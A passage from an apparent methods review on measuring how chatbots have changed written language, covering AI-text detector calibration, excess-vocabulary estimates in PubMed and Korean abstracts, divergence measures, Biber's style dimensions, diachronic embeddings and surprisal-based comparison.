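The extracted text differs too. Pew used Common Crawl's plain text, which includes the menus and cookie notices around an article. These may dilute the signs of AI. Pangram trained the detector on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If Pew applied the same limit, the detector's input would have been little but menus on some pages.

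The cut-off for flagging a page is another likely cause. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and Pew flagged pages that scored 0.2 or more, a cut-off chosen to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but about 90% agreement would be expected by chance because so few pages were flagged. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of theirs, so Pew's procedure was stricter in practice, whether because of the cut-off or the diluted text.

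Visokay and colleagues calculate that, without text extraction or a minimum length, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. At least three percentage points therefore remain unexplained. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would show how much each difference between them contributes to the gap.

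The higher figure is more relevant to someone building a corpus of running text, since the corpus would leave out empty pages.

### Why this calibration cannot show that the baseline is clean

Both calculations treat flags on early pages as mistakes. That is reasonable for estimating the machine-written share in 2026, but it means they can't show whether the baseline contains machine text. In the formula, setting the false-positive rate equal to the share of early pages flagged makes the estimated machine-written share of those pages zero, whatever the real share was.

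Suppose that 1% of .com pages in early 2021 were machine-written, and that the detector caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.1% of pages, almost exactly the share Bestvater and colleagues observed. The calibrated estimate for early 2021 would still be zero. The estimate for 2026 would be only slightly too low, at 14.0% when the true share was 14.9%.

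Visokay and colleagues estimate the early share of machine-written text instead of setting it to zero. Their model starts from an expectation of about 1% in one reference group of pages, and its estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on the tier. These estimates could reflect early machine text or leftover detector error. The researchers also ran Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. They take this as support for treating Open Pangram's flags as mistakes.

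This check may partly depend on the assumption that old text is human. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company trained an earlier version of its detector. The company gathered about 28 million documents from 2021 or before and labelled them all as human. Whenever a partly trained detector flagged one of these documents, the company added it to the training set as another human example. This is a good way to reduce false positives, but if some of the documents were machine translations or GPT-2 output, the detector learned to classify them as human. If Pangram 4 was trained in a similar way, the lack of flags on old pages is partly a result of the same assumption.

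Open Pangram was trained on machine text from models released in 2025, so it may not recognise older kinds of machine text. A low flag rate on the baseline therefore suggests that it contains little chatbot prose, but is weaker evidence that people wrote all of it.

An independent check needs evidence of authorship other than a text's date or a detector's score. Researchers could draw a random sample of baseline texts, including unflagged ones, and look for drafts, revision histories, logs of automated edits or a foreign-language original. The people judging this evidence should not know the detector's scores. To test the judges, researchers could mix in machine text known to date from the period, such as saved GPT-2 output. If the judges found no machine text among 300 random baseline texts, the true share would probably be below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number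 of texts). If they caught only half of the planted texts, the limit would be about 2%.

The later sample needs a similar check, because adoption can make human writing look machine-written. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text. If people pick up such words from chatbots, a detector may flag more of what they write, and researchers would mistake adoption for replacement. To measure this effect, researchers need new text each year from people observed writing without AI.

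One collection, AITDNA, comes close to this. It has 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors, who wrote 95 of them without AI. For each of the rest, it records how much a model wrote. But 95 human texts are too few to measure a low error rate. Even if a detector classified all 95 as human, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, nearly three times the rate assumed for Pew's .com pages.

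## Measuring change in word frequency and style

Once researchers have a baseline and a matching later sample, they can look for drift by counting words, without deciding who wrote each text. The best-known way to do this is the excess-vocabulary method, which Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) introduced for biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They took the idea from research on excess mortality, which estimates a pandemic's toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

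### How the excess-vocabulary method works

For any one word, the calculation has five steps:

1. For each year, find the share of documents that contain the word at least once.
2. Fit a trend to the years before language models came into wide use.
3. Extend the trend to the later year, which gives the expected share, *q*.
4. Find the share of documents that actually contain the word in that year, *p*.
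5. Calculate the gap, *p* − *q*, and the ratio, *p* / *q*.

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this for the Korean verb *sisahada*, "suggest" or "imply". It appeared in 4.3% of abstracts in 2018 and 4.6% in 2022. A straight line fitted to those five years reaches 5.3% in 2026, but the verb appeared in 21.4% of abstracts from January to August of that year:

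gap = 21.4 − 5.3 = 16.1 percentage points

ratio = 21.4 / 5.3 ≈ 4

Of the 32,630 abstracts from 2026 in the analysis, about 5,250 more contained the verb than the old trend predicts.

The gap is better for finding changes in common words, and the ratio is better for rare ones. A word that goes from 0.1% of documents to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 points, while one that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. In the biomedical abstracts of 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28, while "potential" had one of the largest gaps, at 5.2 points.

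If researchers count the documents that contain a word, an abstract that uses the word six times counts only once. However, a longer document is more likely to contain any given word, so the texts from the two periods need to be of similar length.

Researchers have to choose how to draw the trend. Kobak and colleagues used only the last two years before ChatGPT and never let the expected share fall, so for 2024 they calculated:

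*q* = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021, or zero if that is negative)

Lee's line uses five years, so a single unusual year affects it less. The largest Korean gap in 2026 was 16.8 points under the two-year rule and 16.1 under the five-year rule, so the choice made little difference to it.

### When the gap is a lower bound on machine text

The gap can also say something about how many documents a language model has written or edited. The earlier formula for the machine share of a sample works for shares of documents too. If *β* is the share of documents that a model has processed, and *m* is the share of those documents that contain the word, then:

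*β* = (*p* − *q*) / (*m* − *q*)

Nobody knows *m* for the models and prompts that authors used. But *m* − *q* cannot be more than 1, so *β* must be at least *p* − *q*. On this reasoning, a model processed at least 16.1% of the Korean abstracts from 2026. The true share could be much higher. When Lee had Claude Sonnet 5 write abstracts of realistic length, 41% contained *sisahada*. If processed abstracts contained the word at that rate, *β* would be 16.1 / (41 − 5.3) ≈ 45%.

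The lower bound assumes that the word would have kept to its old trend without language models, and that all of the excess was produced with a model's help. The second assumption is harder to defend because people may pick up words from chatbots, and there is evidence that they do so in speech. If half of the extra abstracts came from authors who had picked up the verb and used it unaided, the lower bound on processed abstracts would fall to about 8%.

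Even without the second assumption, 16.1% is a lower bound on the share of abstracts whose wording departs from the old trend. "Processed" also covers everything from light editing to writing the full draft.

### Content words under Covid, style words in 2024

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. To get a higher bound than any single word could give, they counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The gap in 2024 was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "across". They averaged the two gaps and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

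The researchers picked the ten common words by hand to make the gap as large as possible, which tends to inflate it. They found the rarer words automatically, so the close agreement between the two sets suggests that the inflation is small.

The researchers also ran the analysis on each earlier year. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one point. There were up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic and 454 in 2024. They sorted all the excess words into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without knowing which year each came from. Almost all the excess words were content words in the Covid years and style words in 2024. Two thirds of the 2024 style words were verbs, whereas most content words were nouns.

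| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of excess words | 190 | 454 |
| Main kind | Content | Style |
| Examples | "covid", "pandemic" | "delves", "underscores" |
| Gap for a set of words | 6.9 points (four Covid words) | 13.5 points (average of two sets of style words) |

A new disease explains why thousands of papers suddenly contain its name, but it is much harder to think of a medical event that would make authors in unrelated fields start using the word "underscores".

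*Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) looked at groups of words with similar meanings in PubMed abstracts and found that most or all of the words in a group often became more common together, so the change doesn't seem to be one synonym replacing another. One exception was "important", which became less common. In preprints on AI and on statistics, *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that the connecting word "thereby" was more common than the earlier trend predicts, and "hence" was less common. A study that only counted connecting words as a group could miss both changes.

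### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the work to the full text of 1.19 million papers. They also tightened the bound. Since *m* cannot be more than 1:

*β* ≥ (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the new formula divides it by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word, which gives 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%.

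If a set of words is large enough, nearly every processed paper will contain at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with a large standard error, and treated the highest remaining result as an estimate of the true share. In simulated data where the true share was known, the estimate was always within two percentage points of it.

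By this method, 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of language model use, as did 68% of abstracts. A paper counts toward the 89% if a model edited any part of it, so the figure doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the text. Longer sections also have more room for marker words, so the researchers compared sections using a random 255-word passage from each. They found signs of model use in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

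The new formula is more sensitive to errors in the trend. A large set of words has a high expected share even without language models, which makes 1 − *q* small. When Lee applied the formula to Korean abstracts, the highest result came from a set with an expected share of 94%, and an error of one point in that share would have moved the estimate by 3.1 points. Choosing the best set on the same abstracts used for the estimate also seems to inflate the result. Lee got 81.1% for 2026 that way, and 72.1% after choosing the set on other journals.

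Another approach is to estimate *m* directly, by having a model produce text and counting its words. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used word frequencies to estimate the machine-modified share of 1.1 million papers. But such estimates depend on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

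### Korean abstracts from 2018 to 2026

Lee's study covers 398,296 Korean-language abstracts from 2,282 journals. It is especially useful because it measures how far the method goes wrong when there is nothing to find. (Lee doesn't write code. Anthropic's Claude Code agent wrote all the analysis code and the English text under Lee's direction, and the code and frequency tables are public.)

To measure the error, Lee ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis on years that language models cannot have affected. One of them fitted a trend to 2017 and 2018 and used it to predict 2022. Any excess in 2022 must then come from chance, changing topics or a poor trend line. The further ahead the trend has to reach, the larger this false excess becomes, so each real result needs a placebo that reaches equally far:

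| Year | Largest gap for one word | Largest placebo gap for one word | Gap for a set of words | Largest placebo gap for a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No words qualified | No words qualified |
| 2024 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 20.6 | 2.9 |
| 2026 (January–August) | 16.1 | 2.2 | 33.0 | 2.9 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the single-word columns include only words with a ratio of at least 1.5. Without this cutoff, very common words can produce placebo gaps of up to 6.3 points, because a small relative change in a word that appears in half of all abstracts amounts to several points.

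Lee chose each set of words using one half of the journals and measured it on the other half, so a word chosen because of a chance rise in the first half has no advantage in the second. The set for 2026 has 47 words. About 60% of abstracts contained at least one of them, compared with an expected 27%. The 95% interval for the gap is 30.8 to 35.4 percentage points.

Korean abstracts showed nothing unusual in 2023. *Sisahada* began to rise in the second half of 2024, climbed through 2025 and levelled off in spring 2026. The English abstracts of the same articles had already changed in 2023, so the delay in Korean can't be due to different authors or journals. Perhaps the authors first used chatbots for English, or early chatbots wrote less usable Korean.

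Plain expressions became rarer as formal ones spread. "Look into" appeared in 1.3% of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 5.7%. Abstracts that used formal words also became less likely than others to use plain ones. In 2019, abstracts with one of five rising words were about as likely as the rest to contain "take a look at". By 2026, 7.3% of abstracts with a rising word contained the phrase, compared with 12.7% of the rest. This would be expected if whole abstracts were switching to a more formal style, though an author who had learned that style could produce the same pattern without a model.

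### Marker words that go out of date

Some of the Korean marker words have become less common. "Contribute" rose to 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. To find out why, Lee had five models write, edit or translate 1,437 Korean abstracts. Two models from 2024, one American and one Korean, used "contribute" in 77% and 72% of the abstracts they wrote. Three models from 2026 used it in 5% to 20%, and they used words that were still becoming more common, such as "elucidate", more often than the 2024 models did. The vocabulary appears to depend more on a model's year than on its maker, although five models are too few to establish this.

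An old list of marker words can make the style of language models seem to be declining while newer markers are becoming more common. Lee tracked 33 well-known markers, including "delve" and "showcase", in the English abstracts. About 10% of abstracts contained at least one of them before 2023, 41% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. Words from a set chosen for 2026 appeared in 49% of abstracts in 2025 and 64% in 2026.

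People may also avoid a word once it becomes well known as a marker. Geng and Trotta, whom Lee cites, found that "delve" became less common after it was widely discussed, while less famous markers kept becoming more common. Keeping the full table of word frequencies for every year is therefore better than keeping a list of markers, because the table lets researchers choose new markers and look up their history.

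A large excess in a word's frequency, even at the right time, isn't enough to attribute the word to language models. For example, "structural" rose from 2.4% of Korean abstracts in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, the third-largest gap among the style words Lee lists, yet it appeared in only 0% to 6% of the output from the models Lee tested. The increase may come from a tool Lee did not test, or Korean academics may have adopted the word for their own reasons.

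### Three sources of false excess

Changes in topic are the most obvious source of false excess. Researchers usually exclude content words to avoid this, but content words are hard to separate from style words. When Lee used three language models to sort 82 Korean marker words into style and topic, at least one of them classified half of the words as topical. Keeping only the 12 words from the 2026 set that all three classified as style reduced the gap from 33.0 points to 14.7. Part of that drop occurs simply because a smaller set of words matches fewer abstracts.

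Lee also paired each 2026 abstract with the older abstract from the same journal that had the most similar title. The gap stayed at about 34 points, but most of the paired titles had little in common, so this is not strong evidence that the gap persists between abstracts on the same subject.

New journals can also create an excess. If a new journal supplies 2% of a year's abstracts and all of them contain "mitogenome", the word's frequency gap grows by two percentage points even if no existing journal changes. Something like this happened in PubMed in 2016. Kobak and colleagues left "mitogenome" out of their examples in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), an earlier version of their study, because most uses of the word came from one journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*. Lee kept only journals with at least five abstracts in both periods, which left 1,853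 of the 2,282 journals.

Even an established journal can change its format, which can alter word frequencies. In Lee's first attempt, "conclusion and suggestions" was about 33 times as common as expected in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals had begun to print section labels inside their abstracts. Kobak and colleagues used more than 100 search patterns to remove copyright notices and similar additions from 286,744 abstracts.

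The third source of false differences is how a program divides text into words. Suppose 30% of abstracts in both periods contain "significant", but the older files come from scans in which line-end hyphens split the word in a tenth of the abstracts that contain it. The program will find it in 27% of the old abstracts and 30% of the new ones, a false gap of three points.

Dividing text into words is harder in some languages than in others. Korean verbs take many endings, so a program that treats every form as a separate word will split one large rise in a verb's frequency into many small ones. Separating endings can also mislead. "Structural" in Korean is the noun "structure" with a suffix, and when Lee's program split off the suffix, the noun's gap grew from 20.6 to 27.1 points, which made a change in style look like a change in subject. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a program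 that splits text at spaces counts syllables instead of words.

When texts use a wider variety of words, each word can appear in more of them. Korean abstracts from 2026 contain about 98 different words on average, compared with 87 in 2022, though they are hardly any longer. Adjusting for this lowers the gap for *sisahada* from 16.1 to 13.8 points. The adjustment may be too strict, because language models could have caused the greater variety.

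### The objection that vocabulary is not a calibrated measure

Topaz and Bahl, whose criticism Lee discusses, object that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common machine-generated text is. They also warn against using such shifts to explain who uses language models and why. Calibrating the measure would require testing it on realistic collections with a known share of machine-generated text, and no such collection of Korean abstracts exists.

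Lee accepts the point and shows how much it matters. In the formula for *β*, the gap for the 47 words is 33.0 points and the expected share is 27.0%. Everything then depends on how often processed abstracts contain one of the words:

| How the models processed the abstracts | Abstracts with at least one of the 47 words | Implied share of processed abstracts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted from a title, at realistic length | 61–70% | 77–97% |
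| Rewrote a rough draft | 40–48% | Over 100%, which is impossible |
| Polished a finished abstract | 26–35% | Over 100%, or impossible to calculate |

Real authors presumably do all three, in unknown proportions. Lee therefore reports the lower bound, which doesn't require a value for *m*, as the main result and treats the higher figures as scenarios. The placebo tests calibrate the method at one point, since it gives a result near zero when the true share is zero. Surveys offer a rougher check when the share is high. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents used language models to help with writing. That fits their estimate of 77% of papers for the year.

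The objection is strongest when researchers compare groups. In countries where most people are native English speakers, the share of papers with at least one word from Holzwarth and colleagues' set rose from 92% in 2022 to 96% in 2025. Elsewhere it rose from 79% to 95%. That rise is four times as large in percentage points, but the tighter formula puts model use at 37% in the first group and 72% in the second, about a twofold difference. Even that may be too large, because Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers could be using models just as often but be better at spotting and removing unnatural words.

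The objection matters much less for measuring drift. If "suggest" appears in four times as many abstracts as expected, the language of abstracts has changed, whatever share of them a model processed. Calibration is needed only to divide that change between replacement and adoption.

### Comparing whole vocabularies

A set of markers is a tiny part of the vocabulary. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares all the words at once and expresses the difference between two periods as a single number. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if every word has the same share of the text in both periods and 1 if the two have no words in common. For each word, *B* is its share of the baseline, *L* is its share of the later sample, and *A* is the average of the two:

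divergence = ½ × sum of *B* × log₂(*B* / *A*) + ½ × sum of *L* × log₂(*L* / *A*)

Here is an invented language with only three words:

| Word | Baseline | Later | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "show" | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.0145 |
| "suggest" | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| "underscore" | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.0377 |

The divergence is 0.052. "Show" and "underscore" both changed by 20 points, but "underscore" contributes more than twice as much because it was rarer to begin with. The contributions of individual words are often more informative than the total. Pechenick and colleagues used them to analyze Google Books and found that parentheses accounted for much of the change between decades.

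Small samples make the divergence too large. Even two samples from the same source will differ by chance, and the formula counts every difference as positive. If each sample has *n* words and the vocabulary has *K* different words, the false divergence is on average about:

(*K* − 1) / (4 × *n* × 0.693)

With three different words and samples of 20 words each, the formula gives 0.036, more than two thirds of the result in the example. With samples of 2,000 words each, it gives 0.0004. A realistic vocabulary needs far more text. With 10,000 different words, samples of 100,000 words each also give about 0.036. The formula is only approximate when many words occur just once or twice, as they do in any real corpus.

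A more reliable check is to pool the documents from both periods, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the divergence. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the divergence gets by chance. Researchers should shuffle whole documents rather than individual words, because words cluster within documents.

The divergence also does not account for the earlier trend. To allow for it, researchers can compare the divergence between 2022 and 2025 with that between 2019 and 2022, although the pandemic would affect the result. No measure based on frequency can detect a change in a word's meaning if the word's frequency stays the same. Miletić and Falk, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found changes in the contexts of words as well as in their frequency.

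### Biber's dimensions of style

Style includes grammar as well as word choice. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives, in a wide range of English texts. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of features whose frequencies vary together, and interpreted each group as a dimension of style. The first dimension runs from "involved" language, with many contractions and first-person pronouns, to "informational" language, with many nouns and long words. Conversation scores about 35 on this dimension and official documents about −18.

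To score a text, researchers express each feature as a number of standard deviations above or below its average in a reference corpus. They add up the features at one end of the dimension and subtract those at the other. The invented figures below use just three features, measured in newspaper columns:

| Uses per 1,000 words | Baseline average | Standard deviation between authors | Later average | Change in standard deviations |
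|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 12 | 8 | 8 | −0.5 |
| First-person pronouns | 30 | 15 | 24 | −0.4 |
| Nouns | 200 | 25 | 215 | +0.6 |

Nouns count against involvement, so the score changes by −0.5 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −1.5.

That number means little without a comparison, and the natural one is how much human authors differ from each other. If the full scores of columnists in the baseline have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average has moved by 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 standard deviations. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the average column now reads as more informational than those of about 73% of the earlier columnists. If the standard deviation were 15 instead, the same change would be only 0.1 standard deviations, and few readers would notice. With enough columns, both changes would be statistically significant.

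Researchers have to calculate the standard deviation from authors in the same register. If they combined conversation, fiction and legal documents, it would be so large that almost any change in newspaper columns would look trivial. As with single words, researchers should compare the later average with the earlier trend.

Biber's features are less affected than marker words when one model replaces another. Within a year, a new model may drop "delve" but still use many nouns and few contractions. However, Biber's features are harder to measure, because a program has to identify parts of speech and grammatical constructions. Researchers need to run the same version of that program on texts from both periods, as with text extraction.

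## Comparing periods with models trained on dated text

Linguists use embeddings to measure changes in meaning, which word counts can miss. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that gives a word a position in an abstract space. A program calculates each word's position from the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar contexts, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", end up close together.

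### A separate map for each period

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained separate embeddings on each decade of text in English, French, German and Chinese, going back as far as 1800. One of the programs they used, word2vec, represents each word as a list of numbers, which it adjusts to predict the words that appear within four places of that word.

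Word2vec starts from random numbers, so the maps for two decades can have the same layout but face different ways. The researchers therefore rotate one map onto the other. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the tables of positions in the two periods, they look for the rotation *Q* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*Q* *W*₁ − *W*₂‖²

This is the sum of the squared distances between each word's rotated old position and its new one. Rotating a map doesn't alter any of the distances within it. Hamilton and colleagues then measure how far a single word has moved by the cosine distance between its old position *a* and its new position *b*:

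cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The distance is 0 if both positions lie in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

"Broadcast" used to mean scattering seed, and from about 1920 it also meant transmitting by radio. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, one high for farming words and the other high for radio words, although the numbers in real embeddings seldom have such clear meanings. Suppose also that "broadcast" moved from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.96). Both positions have length 1, so the distance between them is 1 − (0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96) ≈ 0.46. A word that moved from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) would have a distance of 0.04.

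On Google Books, word2vec correctly identified the direction of all 28 known shifts in meaning. Finding unknown shifts was harder. Hamilton and colleagues judged that seven of the ten words that moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s had really changed meaning. "Romance" was on the list because some of the scanned books had advertisements on their covers. They used fiction because scientific terms dominated the list for English books as a whole, the composition problem that Pechenick and colleagues had described.

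The rotation also relies on most words keeping their positions. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, aligns its maps using 210 anchor words and reports how much mismatch remains. If that mismatch is large, a big distance for one word may only mean that the two maps fit together badly.

### Comparing a word's uses in context

A single position per word blends all its meanings. Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020), in *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations*, instead used BERT, a language model from 2018 that gives every occurrence of a word its own embedding, based on the surrounding text. They sorted each word's occurrences into clusters of similar uses and compared the clusters' shares in different periods, using the same Jensen–Shannon divergence that can compare whole vocabularies. They also tried a measure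 that needs no clusters:

average pairwise distance = sum of the distances between every earlier use and every later use / (number of earlier uses × number of later uses)

This measure can rank words in the wrong order. Suppose that two uses of a word are 0.2 apart if they have the same sense and 0.8 apart if they don't. In the first period "broadcast" always refers to sowing seed, and in the second a fifth of its uses refer to radio. In both periods, half the uses of "date" refer to the fruit and half to the calendar.

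| Measure | "broadcast" (new sense in 20% of uses) | "date" (no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of the senses' shares | 0.11 | 0 |
| Average distance to the closest match | (0.20 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.26 | 0.20 |

The average pairwise distance is higher for the word that hasn't changed. The divergence ranks the words correctly, but only if the clusters correspond to senses. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) proposes the measure in the last row, which pairs each use with the most similar use from the other period. Every early use of "broadcast" has a close match among the later ones (0.20 on average), but a fifth of the later uses have no close match among the early ones, which raises the average from later to early to 0.32.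 The difference between the two directions indicates that a sense has appeared rather than disappeared.

Goworek and Dubossarsky tested such measures on words in seven languages, using people's ratings of how much each word's meaning had changed. With a model trained to tell word senses apart, a variant of their measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.64 for average pairwise distance. With general-purpose models, the correlations were around 0.40 and 0.35. They also cite Umarova and colleagues, who applied such methods to entire vocabularies and found that many of the highest scores reflected a change of topic or type of text.

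Even words with stable meanings get high scores for change on real text. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) provides web text in 41 languages from 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024. In English, the words closest to "AI" were "multiplayer" and "NPCs" (characters in video games) in the earliest period, and included "generative" and "ChatGPT" in 2024. The average pairwise distance between 2020–2021 and 2024 was 0.48 for "AI", but it was also 0.42 for "legislative", which Fedorova and colleagues chose as an example of a stable term. A score of 0.48 alone is therefore weak evidence that a word's meaning has changed.

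### Laws of change that held in shuffled text

Hamilton and colleagues had proposed a "law of conformity", which states that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested it on text with no real change between decades, which they made by shuffling five-word phrases from a century of English fiction so that each "decade" contained phrases from all ten. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

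The correlation arises because a word's position is estimated from a sample, and a rare word's estimate rests on few occurrences, so it varies more from one sample to the next. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the expected cosine distance between two samples of the same word is above zero whenever the samples vary. They also drew 30 samples from books of a single year, 1999, and again rare words seemed to change more. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) mentions evidence that the law also "holds" between genres and between political actors, where the comparison isn't over time.

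A second proposed law, that words with many senses change faster, had little more support. Frequency and number of senses together explained 68% of the variation in the real decades and 60% in the shuffled ones. Meanings did change, however, since words moved further on average in the real decades than in the shuffled ones.

The problem is particularly serious for studies of language models, because marker words went from rare to common. Suppose that "delves" occurs 40 times in the baseline and 1,000 times in the later sample. Its baseline position will be so uncertain that the word may seem to have moved even if people use it exactly as before. A study of meaning change after ChatGPT therefore needs several checks:

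- Train word2vec several times on each period, since the random start alone moves words about.
- Shuffle whole documents between the periods many times, while keeping the number of occurrences in each group roughly the same (40 and 1,000 for "delves"), and count only the distance above what shuffling produces. This is cheap with embeddings from a model such as BERT, because the computer only has to relabel the ones it has stored. With word2vec, every shuffle requires new training.
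- Run a placebo test on two earlier periods that are equally far apart, to see how much meanings usually change in that time.
- Allow for the number of words tested. If 10,000 words are tested and each passes when its distance is in the top 0.1% of its shuffles, about 10 unchanged words will pass by chance.
- Read the sentences behind the highest scores with the dates hidden, to find out whether the sense has changed or only the topic.

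The periods also have to be divided at the right date. The last period in *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) runs from 2020 to 2024, so the same embeddings combine text from before and after ChatGPT's release. That suits a study of the effects of events such as the pandemic, but the result can't isolate the effect of chatbots.

### Meaning change in research papers since ChatGPT

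Miletić and Falk compared language technology papers from before and after generative AI became widely used: 20,259 from 2020–2022 and 17,501 from July 2023 to December 2024, with about 100 million words in each group. They avoided rotation by measuring how similar a word is to its 100 nearest neighbours within each period. If the neighbours become more similar to it, writers are probably using the word in a narrower range of contexts.

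By this measure, "ensure" became narrower and "utilize" slightly broader. The researchers then clustered the uses of each word in context. In one cluster, where "utilize" typically meant "use to the fullest potential", 60% of the examples were older. In another, where it typically meant just "make use of", 56% were newer. If each period supplied half the examples, these clusters are only 10 and 6 points from an even split, so the shift is modest.

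To check whether language models were responsible, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022. Many of the general-purpose words whose frequency had risen or fallen in the papers changed in the same direction in the improved passages. This is good evidence about word frequency, but the check did not cover meaning. Across the vocabulary, words that became more common also tended to become broader in meaning (a correlation of −0.26 between increased use and similarity to neighbours). Miletić and Falk report no shuffled-text control in the main text, so some of that correlation could be another effect of frequency on the embeddings. It is therefore plausible that ChatGPT changed what words mean in these papers, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it changed which words authors choose.

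### Scoring later text with a model of the baseline

Embeddings compare periods word by word. A language model trained only on the baseline corpus can score whole passages, because it assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. A word's surprisal is a measure of how improbable the word was:

surprisal = log₂(1 / probability)

A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 4,096 has 12 bits. The average over a text of *N* words is its cross-entropy:

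cross-entropy = (1 / *N*) × sum of the surprisals of all the words

If later text scores more bits per word than baseline text, it is less like the baseline. The baseline text must be kept out of the model's training data, because models are unusually good at predicting text they were trained on.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 words from each period:

| Kind of word | Words | Bits each, held-out baseline | Bits each, later text | Extra bits |
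|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50 | 12 | 16 | 200 |
| Topic words | 200 | 10 | 10.5 | 100 |
| All other words | 750 | 4 | 4.2 | 150 |
| Average per word | | 5.6 | 6.05 | 0.45 |

Two thirds of the 0.45-bit gap comes from new names and topics, which would have appeared without chatbots. Only the remaining third might reflect a change in style. This division is approximate, because an unfamiliar name also makes the words after it harder to predict.

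The gap can also hide drift. Chatbot prose tends to be predictable, so detectors such as Binoculars can use predictability as a signal. If half of the later text were machine-written and scored 5.15 bits per word, and the human half scored 6.05, the average would be 5.6, the same as the baseline. Researchers should therefore publish the whole spread of scores as well as the average.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests how to separate style from topic. They removed the questions that required modern knowledge from a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, which hardly changed most models' scores. They then had a modern model rewrite some of the remaining questions in older prose. After the rewriting, the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of their own model, trained on pre-1914 text, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The rewriting also changed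 some of the content ("baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth"), so the effect isn't due to style alone.

Kocur isolated vocabulary more strictly by putting Polish words from before and after 1918 into matching contexts. The largest of Kocur's models had a prediction loss about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, while two modern models showed no such gap. (Researchers often use bits per byte because different models divide text into pieces of different sizes. At six bytes per English word, 5.6 bits per word is about 0.93 bits per byte.) A study of drift could apply the same method to pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain "use" or "utilize".

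### Models with a date cut-off

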